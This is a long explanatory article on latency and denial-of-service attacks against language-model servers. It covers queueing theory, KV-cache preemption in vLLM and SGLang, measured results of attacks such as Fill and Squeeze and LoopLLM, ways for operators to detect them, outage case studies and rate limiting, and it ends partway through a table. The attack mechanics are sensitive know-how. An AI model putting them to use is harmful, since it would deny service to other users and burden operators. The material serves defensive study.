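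Modiano's derivation in *M/G/1 Queues*, a set of MIT lecture slides, helps explain why. A new request first waits for the one in progress. In the example, the server is working on a slow request 30% of the time, with an average of 3 seconds left, and on an ordinary one 50% of the time, with an average of 0.05 seconds left, so this first wait averages 0.925 seconds. The new request must then wait for those already in the queue, which were delayed in the same way. This multiplies the delay by 1 / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. Here ρ is 0.8, so the average wait is 5 × 0.925, or again about 4.6 seconds.

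If the extra work had come as three more ordinary requests per second, the server would still have been busy 80% of the time, but the mean wait would have been only 0.2 seconds. The formula squares the service times, so a few very long requests add much more to the wait than many short ones with the same total service time. According to *Queue & AI* (2026), the wait depends on the variance of the service time as well as its mean, and a service with more variable requests breaks down faster as the load increases. The table shows this for the same server at different rates of ordinary requests.

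| Ordinary requests per second | Mean wait without the slow requests | Mean wait with them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 s | 1.8 s |
| 5 | 0.05 s | 4.6 s |
| 6 | 0.08 s | 9.3 s |
| 6.5 | 0.09 s | 18.7 s |

At 7 ordinary requests per second, the slow requests raise the server's utilization, ρ, to 1, and the queue grows without limit. Without them, the server would be busy 70% of the time and the mean wait would be 0.12 seconds.

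These figures depend on requests arriving at random. If the slow requests came exactly 20 seconds apart, the mean wait at 5 ordinary requests per second would be about 1.9 seconds instead of 4.6, because the queue would normally clear before the next slow request arrived. With random arrivals, some slow requests come close together and their delays add up. The formula also describes a single machine. When one queue feeds several machines, a slow request occupies only one of them, and the others keep processing requests.

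Some AI services still behave much like the simple queue. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) tested a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search. Long documents and short search queries shared one queue, so the queries waited while the server processed the documents.

### Fixed and continuous batches

Servers that generate text normally process requests in batches, because each extra request adds little time. To produce a token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. In *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024) found that the number of tokens a GPU generated per second rose almost in proportion to the batch size.

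With fixed batches, the server runs a group of requests together and starts the next group only when all of them have finished. Suppose a batch has 16 requests and each step takes 0.02 seconds. Fifteen replies of 10 tokens are complete after 0.2 seconds, but if the sixteenth runs to 500 tokens, the batch lasts 10 seconds, and 15 of the 16 places are empty for the last 9.8. A customer who arrives just after the batch starts waits almost 10 seconds, however short their request, as they would behind the same long request in a single queue.

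Continuous batching removes this problem. At each step, every running request receives one more token. Finished requests then leave the batch, and waiting ones take their places, so a new request waits for one step instead of a whole batch (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023). The same paper, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, introduced vLLM, now a widely used open-source program for running language models. At similar response times, vLLM handled up to 22 times as many requests per second as FasterTransformer, an older program without continuous batching, though better use of memory also contributed to the gain.

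Long prompts can cause a different delay. The server must process a prompt before writing the first token of the answer. If it processes a very long prompt in one step, every answer in progress stops until that step ends. Agrawal and colleagues recorded pauses of several seconds in vLLM while a 34-billion-parameter model was summarising scientific papers on two GPUs.

Chunked prefill solves this problem by splitting long prompts into chunks. At each step, the server first generates the next tokens for answers in progress, then uses the rest of a fixed token budget to process part of a new prompt. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, a 100,000-token prompt takes about 49 steps, and other customers keep receiving text throughout. According to vLLM's operator guide, *Optimization and Tuning*, vLLM now does this by default whenever it can. Reducing the budget makes answers in progress arrive more smoothly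 but delays the start of new ones.

Requests in the same batch can still slow one another down. At every step, the accelerator reads the model's weights and each request's stored working state, which is larger for longer texts. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* measured the time per output token (TPOT) of a request with 10,000 tokens of text. It was about 8.0 milliseconds when the request ran alone, 11.1 when it shared the batch with one 128,000-token request, and 14.4 when it shared the batch with two. An ordinary customer summarising a long contract slows other requests just as an attacker would.

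### Long answers on a server with free memory

Continuous batching should therefore protect other customers from most of the attacks that lengthen answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, running Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The server could process 16 requests at once. Between half and three-quarters of the requests were attacks made with LoopLLM, which gets a model stuck repeating itself.

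Other users' requests slowed only slightly. Their time to first token (TTFT) rose by 3% to 5.7%, and their time per output token (TPOT) rose by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%. An attacker's request can produce an answer thousands of tokens long, but it takes up only one of the 16 places, so ordinary requests keep passing through the others.

The paper also derives a limit for the average delay that one hostile request adds to another user's TTFT:

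extra delay ≤ P / B

Here P is the time the server needs to process the hostile prompt and B is the number of places in the batch. If P is 0.1 seconds and B is 16, the extra delay is at most about 6 milliseconds. The formula does not include the length of the hostile answer.

Long answers are nearly harmless to other customers only while the server has places and memory to spare. The average number of places they occupy is the number of requests arriving per second multiplied by how many seconds each answer runs. At 0.02 seconds per token, an answer of 4,000 tokens runs for 80 seconds. One such request every 20 seconds fills 4 of the 16 places on average, while one every 5 seconds fills all 16, and everyone else has to queue. This is consistent with the ThinkTrap experiments, in which long answers cut throughput on the researchers' own servers to 1% of normal, if those answers used up the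 places or the memory.

On most servers, memory is likely to run out before the batch reaches its size limit. An operator can raise that limit by changing a setting, but each request still needs memory for its working state.

### When the KV cache fills up

That working state is in the KV cache, and it grows with every token of the prompt and the answer. Kwon and colleagues give figures for OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. For each token, the model stores two lists of 5,120 numbers in each of its 40 layers, at 2 bytes per number:

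2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 = 819,200 bytes

or about 800 kilobytes. On a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, the model's weights take up 26 gigabytes and the KV cache gets 12, enough for about 15,700 tokens. That is room for 157 requests of 100 tokens each, but only 7 of 2,048 tokens, the longest the model allows. A request of that length still takes just one place in the batch, but it uses about an eighth of the memory.

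Models have since become more memory-efficient. Agrawal and colleagues note that Llama 2 70B needs an eighth as much KV cache as the slightly smaller LLaMA 65B. But requests have also become much longer, and some services now accept a million tokens of input.

How servers allocate this memory also matters. Older programs reserved enough space for the longest possible answer as soon as a request started. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the reserved memory held anything useful. vLLM instead allocates small blocks as an answer grows, so many more requests fit. But the server starts answers without reserving all the memory they might need, so it may run out before they are finished.

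This causes two problems, the first of which affects requests that have not started yet. vLLM takes these in order of arrival and checks whether the next one fits in the free memory. If it doesn't, vLLM starts none of the requests behind it, even smaller ones that would fit. Suppose there is room for 500 tokens, and the first request in the queue has a 2,000-token prompt, followed by twenty hotel reviews of 20 tokens each. All twenty reviews would fit, but they have to wait. This delay, called head-of-line blocking, lasts until enough running answers finish, or lose their memory, to make room for the request at the front. Meanwhile, the processor may have plenty of spare capacity.

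The second problem affects answers already in progress. Each answer needs more memory as it grows. When no free blocks are left, the server preempts a request and takes back its memory. Kwon and colleagues described two ways to recover the request's working state. The server can copy it to the computer's main memory and bring it back later, or discard it and compute it again. vLLM now recomputes by default because this has less overhead in the current version.

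If the server interrupts an answer after 1,500 tokens, it later has to process the prompt and all 1,500 tokens again before it can write the next one. This is faster than writing them the first time, since the model can process existing text in parallel. But if memory is still nearly full, the server may soon have to interrupt the same answer or another one. In the worst case, it spends much of its time repeating work while the customer's answer stalls mid-sentence.

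vLLM interrupts the most recent requests first. Kwon and colleagues chose this order for fairness, so that a steady stream of newcomers could not keep an older request from finishing. During an attack the rule can work against ordinary customers. A hostile answer that has been running for several minutes is safe, while a request that has only just started is first in line to lose its memory.

### Attack results on vLLM

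Wang and colleagues built an attack called Fill and Squeeze to exploit this behaviour. It uses long answers to fill the server's memory. The main tests used vLLM version 0.11.2 on one L40S GPU, with 90% of the GPU's memory available for the weights and the KV cache. Ordinary requests, mostly short instructions, arrived at random, and each result is the average of five runs. The table gives ordinary users' mean TTFT in seconds under Fill and Squeeze with plain-language prompts and under three earlier attacks that only try to lengthen answers.

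| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

With prompts from ExtendAttack, Fill and Squeeze raised the mean times further, to 36, 105 and 16 seconds. It also slowed text generation, with plain-language prompts raising the time per output token (TPOT) from 35 to 194 milliseconds on Qwen and from 68 to 244 on Gemma.

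In the paper's table, LoopLLM made ordinary users of Qwen wait 12 times as long for the first token, and ExtendAttack did more damage on the DeepSeek model than the plain-language version of the new attack. These results cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that attacks on answer length alone are largely ineffective against modern servers. Memory seems to explain why some of these attacks delay other users and others don't. Engorgio never caused a preemption on any of the three models, and the wait for the first token hardly changed. Every other attack in the table caused preemptions, and the wait grew. An attack that lengthens answers does almost no harm to other users until the answers fill the KV cache, but it can then do serious harm even if it wasn't designed to.

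Requests waited for their first token mostly because the queue was blocked, not because preempted work had to be repeated. On Gemma, LoopLLM caused 3,414 preemptions and a mean time to first token (TTFT) of 3.5 seconds, while Fill and Squeeze caused 1,367 preemptions and a mean TTFT of 98 seconds.

The two best-known results also differ in how the delay was spread across requests. On Qwen, the 99th percentile (P99) of TTFT was 400 seconds, so the slowest 1% of requests account for at least 4 of the 11 seconds in the mean. A minority of users waited a very long time, and many others may have noticed little delay. On Gemma, the P99 was 168 seconds and the mean was 98, which is possible only if long waits were common. Gemma may have done so badly because it is the largest of the three models and its weights leave less GPU memory for the KV cache.

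Plain-language prompts were enough to produce these results. The hostile requests in each run would have cost less than a dollar at the token prices the paper assumes, so price alone would not deter such an attack on a server this small.

The results depend on vLLM's default settings, however. All customers shared one pool of memory with no limit per customer. The server admitted requests in order of arrival and preempted the newest first. Nothing filtered the prompts, but filters that look for unnatural text would have let the plain-language ones through. According to Wang and colleagues, strict quotas for each customer, hard caps on answer length and letting smaller requests skip ahead in the queue would each weaken the attack. The attack was also much weaker on a fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, where ordinary users' mean TTFT under attack was 0.13 seconds, which they attribute to strict limits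 on answer length.

The team ran all the attacks on its own server, with models far smaller than the ones that large providers sell. The paper's closest evidence from a commercial setting comes from a production service that an industry partner let the team observe but not attack. This service ran a model with 235 billion parameters on groups of eight GPUs. It used the same version of vLLM and served requests in order of arrival, so at least one real deployment has kept some of these defaults. During the team's observations, the KV cache was never more than 63% full, so the service had memory to spare. In the busiest stage, the team received about 4 million pieces of streamed text, and only 56 came more than a second after the previous one. The observations don't show how much extra load the service could have taken.

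### Different behaviour on SGLang

SGLang, another open-source server program, handles memory more cautiously. Before it starts a request, it reserves up to 4,096 tokens from a token budget for the answer. Suppose the KV cache has room for 160,000 tokens and every request allows an answer of at least 4,096. Forty requests would use up the budget, even if each answer were only 50 tokens long and most of the memory stayed empty.

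Like vLLM, SGLang stops admitting requests when the budget runs out. It normally gives priority to requests whose opening text it has already processed, but once more than 128 are waiting, it switches to order of arrival. Under either ordering, the first request that doesn't fit blocks those behind it. If the requests already running still need more memory than is available, SGLang sends some of them back to the queue and later recomputes their working state.

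Wang and colleagues ran the same four attacks on SGLang. Ordinary users' mean TTFT, in seconds, was as follows.

| Model | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 12.65 | 6.74 | 42.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 201.03 | 267.30 | 174.79 | 212.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.10 | 1.97 | 57.53 | 55.07 |

The earlier attacks were often much more harmful on SGLang than on vLLM. Engorgio had no effect on Gemma under vLLM but made users wait more than three minutes under SGLang. The new attack was no longer clearly the worst, since one of the older attacks caused a longer mean wait on two of the three models. Wang and colleagues attribute the older attacks' stronger effect to the advance reservations, which let requests with long expected answers exhaust the budget before the memory is full.

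Once an answer had started, though, it came at a fairly steady pace. Under Fill and Squeeze, TPOT for Qwen was 56 milliseconds on SGLang and 194 on vLLM. Reserving memory in advance seems to have moved much of the delay from the middle of the answer to the beginning. An operator would therefore prefer SGLang if comparing only TPOT, but vLLM if comparing only TTFT.

### From a costly request to a failed service

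Gu and colleagues describe the conditions under which a request that uses a lot of computation causes a service failure. Nearly all of these conditions are properties of the service around the model.

One is slack, meaning either spare capacity or spare time. In the single-queue example, the same slow requests caused a mean wait of 1.8 seconds on a quiet server and 18.7 seconds on a busy one. The attack that roughly doubled demand on a server multiplied other users' P99 by up to 12.8 because the server was already close to its limit. When Wang and colleagues ran the same attack with the model on four GPUs instead of two, ordinary users' delays fell sharply, and with eight GPUs the attack no longer worked.

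When replies have a deadline, an attack makes them late only if the delay exceeds the system's spare time. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on software that tracks objects in video. It measurably slowed the tracker but caused no missed deadlines at 33 milliseconds per frame. The tracker missed deadlines repeatedly only when the researchers allowed changes to the picture four times as large. If a system can process the slowest input an attacker can produce within its deadline, improving the attack will not cause missed deadlines.

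Existing caps and timeouts limit how much server time one input can take. If the server in the queueing example abandons any request after 1 second, the mean wait falls from 4.6 seconds to 0.11, because the formula squares the length of the slow requests. Even if six times as many slow requests then arrive, taking up as much server time as before, the mean wait is only about 0.9 seconds.

Caps can also replace delay with refusals or lost data. Gu and colleagues discuss an attack on a chain of several models in which limits on buffering and other safeguards stopped the delay from building up. But the operator had to choose between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data.

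Delay does more damage when it accumulates. While a single server works on a 6-second request, ordinary requests pile up behind it, and the server needs time to catch up. If S is the length of the slow request and ρ is the share of time that ordinary requests keep the server busy, the disruption lasts on average

S / (1 − ρ)

At 50% ordinary load, a 6-second blockage disrupts the service for 12 seconds, and at 90% load the disruption lasts a minute. The disruption can last even longer in software that stores earlier inputs. An attack on vehicle cameras filled the tracking software's memory with false objects, raising the average number from about 20 to nearly 1,700, and the software had to compare every new picture with all of them. A full KV cache causes a similar problem, because each answer to an attacker's request holds its memory until it ends, and the queue keeps growing in the meantime.

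An attacker can slow other users' requests only through resources they share. GPU time and memory receive the most attention, but *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), which used automated testing to look for faults, found another shared resource in vLLM, the control program that sends work to the GPU for all customers. A valid request could hold this program up. Other users' TTFT then rose from milliseconds to seconds, and the useful work done for them fell almost to zero. The server was still running, so a check that only tested whether it was running would have missed the problem. A shortage of CPU time can have a similar effect, and vLLM warns operators that the control program is particularly sensitive to it.

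The last condition is what the customer's software does when a reply is late. If the hotel's website shows the original English review after two seconds, most visitors will hardly mind. If it resends the request every two seconds without cancelling the earlier one, each delay creates more work for a server that is already behind. In a simulation that Gu and colleagues cite, an attack that slowed a self-driving car's cameras led to a crash about 95% of the time. A car that stopped safely when its cameras fell behind would have been stranded instead. Attackers can exploit even a safe fallback. If a system refuses to answer whenever its safety check is inconclusive, anyone who can reliably cause that result can shut the system down without slowing it.

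## Telling an attack from an ordinary overload

The researchers in these experiments knew that an attack was under way because they had started it. An operator sees only a growing queue and has to work out the cause. For a simple service in which each accelerator handles one request at a time,

load = requests per second × machine time per request / number of working machines

and the queue keeps growing when the load is above 1. Suppose a provider has 50 accelerators and receives 200 requests per second that take 0.2 seconds each, for a load of 0.8. Three quite different events could raise it to about 1.2.

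| Event | Requests per second | Average machine time | Working machines | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 200 | 0.20 s | 50 | 0.8 |
| Latency attack (2 extra requests per second, 10 s each) | 202 | 0.30 s | 50 | 1.2 |
| Popular launch | 300 | 0.20 s | 50 | 1.2 |
| Fault that disables 17 machines | 200 | 0.20 s | 33 | 1.2 |

Ordinary customers wait in all three cases, so their response times alone don't identify the cause. The operator also needs to know which of the other quantities changed. A flood of ordinary requests would look much like the launch.

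### Signals an operator can watch

Most serving software already records the figures needed to tell an attack from an ordinary overload. These include error codes, the three-digit numbers that web services attach to failed replies, such as 429 for too many requests, 500 for an internal fault, 503 for an unavailable service and 504 for a timeout.

| Signal | Latency attack | Popular launch | Software fault |
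|---|---|---|---|
| Response-time percentiles by customer | Very high for a few accounts, and for others once shared capacity runs out | Higher for almost everyone | Higher for everyone on one model, region or software version |
| Output tokens per input token | Far above normal for a few accounts | Near normal | Normal, or suddenly higher for everyone if an update stops the model ending its answers |
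| Queue length | Grows at a normal request rate | Grows with the request rate | Grows at a normal rate, or shrinks if requests never arrive |
| KV cache use | High with few requests running | High with many requests running | Keeps climbing if the software fails to free memory |
| Interrupted (preempted) requests | Rise with the number of long answers | Rise with the number of requests | Rise just after a change to software or settings |
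| Answers that reach the length limit | A larger share, mostly from a few accounts | The usual share | A larger share across all accounts |
| Error codes | Mostly 504, with few 429s | 429 and 503 across many accounts | Mostly 500, often from one component |
| Spending | Rises much faster than the number of requests | Rises in step with requests | Falls if requests fail, rises if a program keeps retrying |

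These patterns follow from how the servers work, but real incidents may not fit them neatly. For instance, a launch may bring in customers who want longer answers, or it may overload part of the system and cause a fault.

The ratio of output length to input length works best for translation, where it is normally close to 1. A very long translation of a short text is therefore suspicious whoever sent it. General language models have no standard ratio, so it makes more sense to compare each customer with their past use on the same kind of task, counting hidden reasoning as output.

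Grouping requests by customer can also make a victim look like the attacker. If someone plants a hard problem in a guest review that a hotel feeds to a language model, the hotel's account will have the long answers and the high bill. An operator who logs which documents went into each request can find the review that the slow requests have in common.

Gu and colleagues also suggest monitoring for repetition, truncated answers and unusual inputs. Checking for repetition would have exposed LoopLLM, which gets the model stuck in a loop.

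Operators can also send the service a short, fixed test request every minute or so, with caching turned off. If the wait for the first token grows but the answer stays the same length, the service is short of capacity. If the answer becomes much longer, the model or its settings have probably changed.

Even a good detector will mostly flag innocent customers, because attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 customers are attacking, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags about 509 accounts, fewer than 2% of which are attackers. A person could review that list, but it is a poor basis for rejecting requests automatically. Gu and colleagues give an example from video tracking, where a defence called TrackShield discards suspected false objects when its monitor raises an alarm. On ordinary video, a cautious alarm threshold lowered the tracking accuracy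 score by about one point, while the most sensitive threshold lowered it from 57 to 15.

### Error budgets and alerts

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for how often a service must perform acceptably. An operator might decide that 99% of requests over 30 days should receive their first token within two seconds. The remaining 1% is the error budget. With 10 million requests in the period, 100,000 may miss the target. Operators track how fast they are using up this allowance with the burn rate:

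burn rate = share of requests that miss the target / share allowed to miss it

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. If 15% of requests miss the target, the burn rate is 15 and the budget lasts two days.

Operators commonly set one alert for when the error budget is being used up quickly and another for when it is being used up slowly. An hour at a burn rate of 15 uses about 2% of the month's budget, which may justify waking an engineer. A day at a burn rate of 3 uses 10%, but that can usually wait until morning. A flood that takes the service down will set off the fast alert within minutes, while the slow alert is more useful for detecting an attack that adds a little delay for weeks.

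The choice of target matters more than the thresholds. Many published figures count only the time when a service was down, so a service that answers every request after a 40-second wait could still have perfect uptime. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptimes of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. A target of 99.5% would have allowed 10.8 hours, of which ChatGPT would have used 72% and claude.ai 120%.

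An attacker's requests can make the burn rate misleadingly low or high. Suppose ordinary customers send 100 requests per second and 5 of them miss the target, for a burn rate of 5. If a flood adds 400 requests per second that the service answers quickly, the share of misses drops to 1% and the burn rate to 1, although ordinary customers are no better off. If the target is for complete answers, an attacker's very long requests could instead use up the budget while other customers are unaffected. Calculating the burn rate separately for each group of customers avoids both problems.

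### ChatGPT, November 2023

The best-known attack on a language-model service first appeared to be an unexplained fault. OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), starts at 12:03 p.m. Pacific time on 8 November. OpenAI had a fix in place 38 minutes later, but the outages came back. The company did not attribute them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack" until 7:49 p.m., almost eight hours after the first entry. A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack floods a service with traffic from many machines at once. OpenAI marked the incident as resolved the following afternoon.

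That week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the outages came from unexpectedly high interest in the company's new services, according to The Stack, a technology news site. OpenAI's engineers had made the opposite mistake when ChatGPT launched, taking the rush of real users for a DDoS attack.

A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for attacking OpenAI. In *Affidavit*, a sworn statement supporting criminal charges against one of the group's leaders, FBI agent Elliott Peterson confirms that it did so and caused intermittent outages. He defines DDoS attacks as flooding computers with data or requests. Amazon employees who examined attacks on Amazon customers told him that the traffic came through devices set up to forward it automatically.

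CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the investigation, describes an operation run by two brothers, who used rented high-bandwidth servers and looked for API endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) that would fail when overwhelmed with requests. The evidence points to a flood, since OpenAI mentions only traffic and neither Peterson nor CrowdStrike mentions prompts designed to make a model run longer. The method may still have had something in common with a latency attack, because an endpoint that fails this way might be one that does a lot of work per request.

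### DeepSeek, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025 and quickly became famous, so it had to handle a launch and an attack at the same time. According to its incident log (DeepSeek, 2025), the company began investigating poor performance at 9:33 p.m. Chinese time on 27 January. Less than three hours later, it blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations, which would have relieved the service whether the extra load came from attackers or new users. It closed the incident on 8 February without stating the kind of attack.

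*The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by the Chinese security firm NSFOCUS, lists three waves of attacks on DeepSeek's API between 25 and 27 January, lasting 35 minutes on average, and two longer ones on its chat service. All were mainly reflection attacks, in which the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. This traffic clogs the network connection and never reaches the model. When DeepSeek moved its services to a new address on 28 January, similar attacks followed within hours.

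The other firm, XLab, divided the attacks into three phases, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). The first, in early January, consisted of suspected attacks through web proxies, and the second, from 20 January, consisted mostly of reflection attacks. In the third, on 27 and 28 January, attacks surged and the main method became web requests, sent through proxies, that imitated normal users. XLab considered these much harder to defend against. On 30 January it saw at least two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) join in, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

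The timing suggests that the imitation user requests did more damage than the reflection attacks. The last wave NSFOCUS recorded against the API before the outage started at 6:09 p.m. on 27 January. If that wave lasted about as long as the average, it ended nearly three hours before DeepSeek's log begins, but the outage coincided with XLab's third phase.

That phase is also the only part of either incident in which inputs that need unusually heavy computation seem at all likely, because requests that imitate users can reach the model. XLab did not report what the requests contained or whether they reached the model. A flood of ordinary questions, or of attempts to load the login page, would fit XLab's description equally well.

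### Three outages on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within about an hour and a half of each other. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the start of Claude's errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. OpenAI's trouble began at about 14:43, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). None of the companies reported a coordinated attack, though the timing might suggest one.

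Anthropic attributed its outage to an infrastructure issue, which was over by 16:16 UTC. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". Some of its services were down for about three and a half hours. OpenAI found a routing error that had kept some users from reaching ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. It fixed the error after about 34 minutes, but a second period of errors followed. No one has shown that the three incidents had a common cause.

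An operator with access to internal figures could have ruled out a latency attack fairly quickly in at least two of these cases. Neither a data centre failure nor a routing failure would make answers longer. A data centre failure also reduces the number of working machines, while a routing failure keeps requests from reaching the model, so the accelerators go idle and the model's queue empties.

An outage at one AI provider can also cause a surge at another. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, notes that many businesses use several providers so that they can switch when one fails. If their software switches automatically, the next provider may receive a sudden wave of legitimate requests, which could look very much like a flooding attack.

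Checking which parts of a service have failed helps narrow down the cause. When Claude's website went down on 2 March 2026, the app had just reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, but the API kept working, according to Tech Newsday's *Claude experiences global outage amid surge in app downloads* (2026). If the website and the API used the same models, the fault was more likely in the website or its login system than in the models.

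### What user complaints measure

Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, examined 3.72 million US reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted "high-signal disruption days", on which a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the combined totals for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

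The increase is real in that far more people complained. However, the total of 51 counts service-days, so one bad day for two services counts twice, and Claude accounts for 39 of them. The other three services together had 12, compared with at most 6 a year earlier.

The way Ookla defines the baseline also inflates Claude's total. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, and those quiet months, about 195 of the study's 471 days, lower its median to the level of one of its calmer days since then. As Claude gained users, a fairly ordinary problem could bring in ten times that many reports. The effect is reversed for ChatGPT, whose median was already high. ChatGPT had four of the five highest daily report counts among the AI services, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, but only two high-signal days in the first quarter of 2026.

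Complaints are good evidence that many people noticed a problem at about the same time, but they are poor evidence of its cause and sometimes even of which service failed. On 3 September users also reported trouble with Gemini, but CircleID found no matching incident in Google's public records. Programs that use an API don't file complaints, and users are unlikely to report a translation to Downdetector for taking three seconds instead of one. A latency attack could therefore do considerable harm without adding to Ookla's count. Regular automated tests avoid some of these problems. ThousandEyes' *Claude Outage Analysis* (2026), for example, uses the company's own monitoring to date a decline in Claude's service on 23 June to about 14:20 UTC.

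### Have latency attacks happened outside research?

None of these records contains a confirmed latency attack on a commercial AI service. MITRE likewise classifies denial of AI service in its catalogue as demonstrated, not realized. The closest case is the slow replies from Azure's translator, but researchers caused them, and only the researchers' own requests are known to have slowed.

An attacker who wants to take down a famous chatbot in public may choose a flood over unusual prompts because floods are cheap and require no knowledge of the model. According to Peterson, Anonymous Sudan advertised its tool at $150 a day for up to 100 attacks, or as little as $1.50 each, and its servers held records of more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Rapper Bot, another botnet for hire, carried out more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims after April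 2025.

Latency attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them, or a provider may have recognised one and did not disclose it. Status pages describe symptoms such as "elevated errors", and a customer who receives an unexpectedly large bill will probably raise it with the provider privately. To confirm an attack publicly, a provider would have to publish figures it normally does not release, such as a jump in tokens per request while the number of requests stayed level.

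When a large service fails for hours, a flood or a fault is still the better first guess. Far fewer outages are documented at small companies that run an open model on a few GPUs, because those outages rarely make the news. These companies' servers are the most similar to the ones that researchers managed to slow down.

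## Rate limits, quotas and caps on work

Rate limits and quotas restrict how much each customer may send, while caps on work restrict how long the model may run on one request. Operators need both, because a latency attack can stay within most rate limits, and a flood can consist entirely of requests within the caps.

### How a token bucket works

Many rate limiters use an algorithm called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to send requests and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that a language model reads, so "permits" is a clearer word. Each customer has an imaginary bucket that holds at most B permits and gains r permits per second. When a request arrives, the software does the following:

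1. It works out how many seconds, t, have passed since it last updated the bucket.
2. It adds the permits earned in that time, up to the maximum: permits = min(B, permits + r × t).
3. It compares the total with the cost of the request, c.
4. If there are enough permits, it subtracts c and passes the request on. If not, it refuses the request, usually with error 429, or makes it wait.

Suppose r is 1 permit per second, B is 10 permits and every request uses one permit. A customer who has sent nothing for a while can send 10 requests at once and then one per second. Over T seconds, at most B + r × T requests get through, so a limit of "60 a minute" allows up to 70 in a single minute. A larger B suits customers whose requests come in bursts. If the hotel's website sends 50 reviews at once to fill a page, a bucket of 10 lets through 10 and refuses 40.

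The size of the bucket can matter more than the headline quota. On the free tier of Azure Translator, Microsoft allows 2 million characters per hour but expects customers to spread them evenly, at about 33,300 per minute. One customer, Blixtor (2023), in *Why has this Azure AI translate request "exceeded request limits"?*, found that the service refused a single text longer than that, even though Azure accepts up to 50,000 characters per request. (Microsoft describes its method as a sliding window, which adds up recent use instead of refilling a bucket, but a window also has a largest burst.)

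### Why counting requests is not enough

Under a limit of 60 requests a minute, a customer whose requests take 0.1 seconds each can use 6 seconds of machine time per minute, while one whose requests take 6 seconds each can use 360, enough to keep six machines fully busy. A limiter that counts requests treats the two customers alike. Shumailov and colleagues concluded from their experiments that ordinary API rate limits do not protect a model's availability.

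A limiter can require more permits for slower requests, but nobody knows how long an answer will be when the request arrives. The limiter can reserve permits for the longest answer allowed and return what the model doesn't use, but then a customer who asks many short questions may hit the limit while using very little. Or it can admit the request and subtract the actual usage afterwards, which lets a customer's balance go negative. Suppose a customer's bucket gains 0.1 seconds of machine time per second, up to 6 seconds. With the bucket full, the customer sends ten requests at once that take 6 seconds each. The limiter admits all ten because it hasn't subtracted anything yet. They use 60 seconds, and the customer then has to wait almost nine minutes before the balance is positive again. That wait is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who was already in the queue behind those ten requests.

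An operator can limit how many requests each customer runs at once. A customer limited to four can never occupy more than four places on the server, however long each request runs.

| Limit on | What it restrains | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Floods of small requests | Requests that run for a long time |
| Input characters | Very large documents | Short texts with very long outputs |
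| Output tokens | Long answers and long reasoning | The work of processing long prompts |
| Simultaneous requests | Machines or batch places one customer can occupy | Requests that take up a lot of memory |
| Spending | The customer's bill | Work that the provider doesn't charge for |

Each of these limits applies to one account, and an attacker may open many. Gu and colleagues tested this on the same service where an attack that doubled demand multiplied other users' delays. In that service, small devices classify pictures themselves and pass uncertain ones to a shared server. A token bucket for each source, combined with priority for known customers, protected those customers but did not limit total requests when the attacker used many identities. Adding one bucket shared by all unidentified sources cut ordinary users' 99th-percentile (P99) delay from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds.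 It also raised the share of legitimate unidentified requests that the server rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%. The devices then had to rely on their own less accurate answers, and estimated accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. That loss may be acceptable during an attack, but an operator would probably not want to keep the shared limit on all year.

### Published limits and charging units

Translation providers publish quite different kinds of limit. The table gives the main ones for real-time requests.

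| Service | Largest request | Rate limit | Basis of charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, conventional model | 50,000 characters | 2 to 200 million characters per hour, by tier | Input characters |
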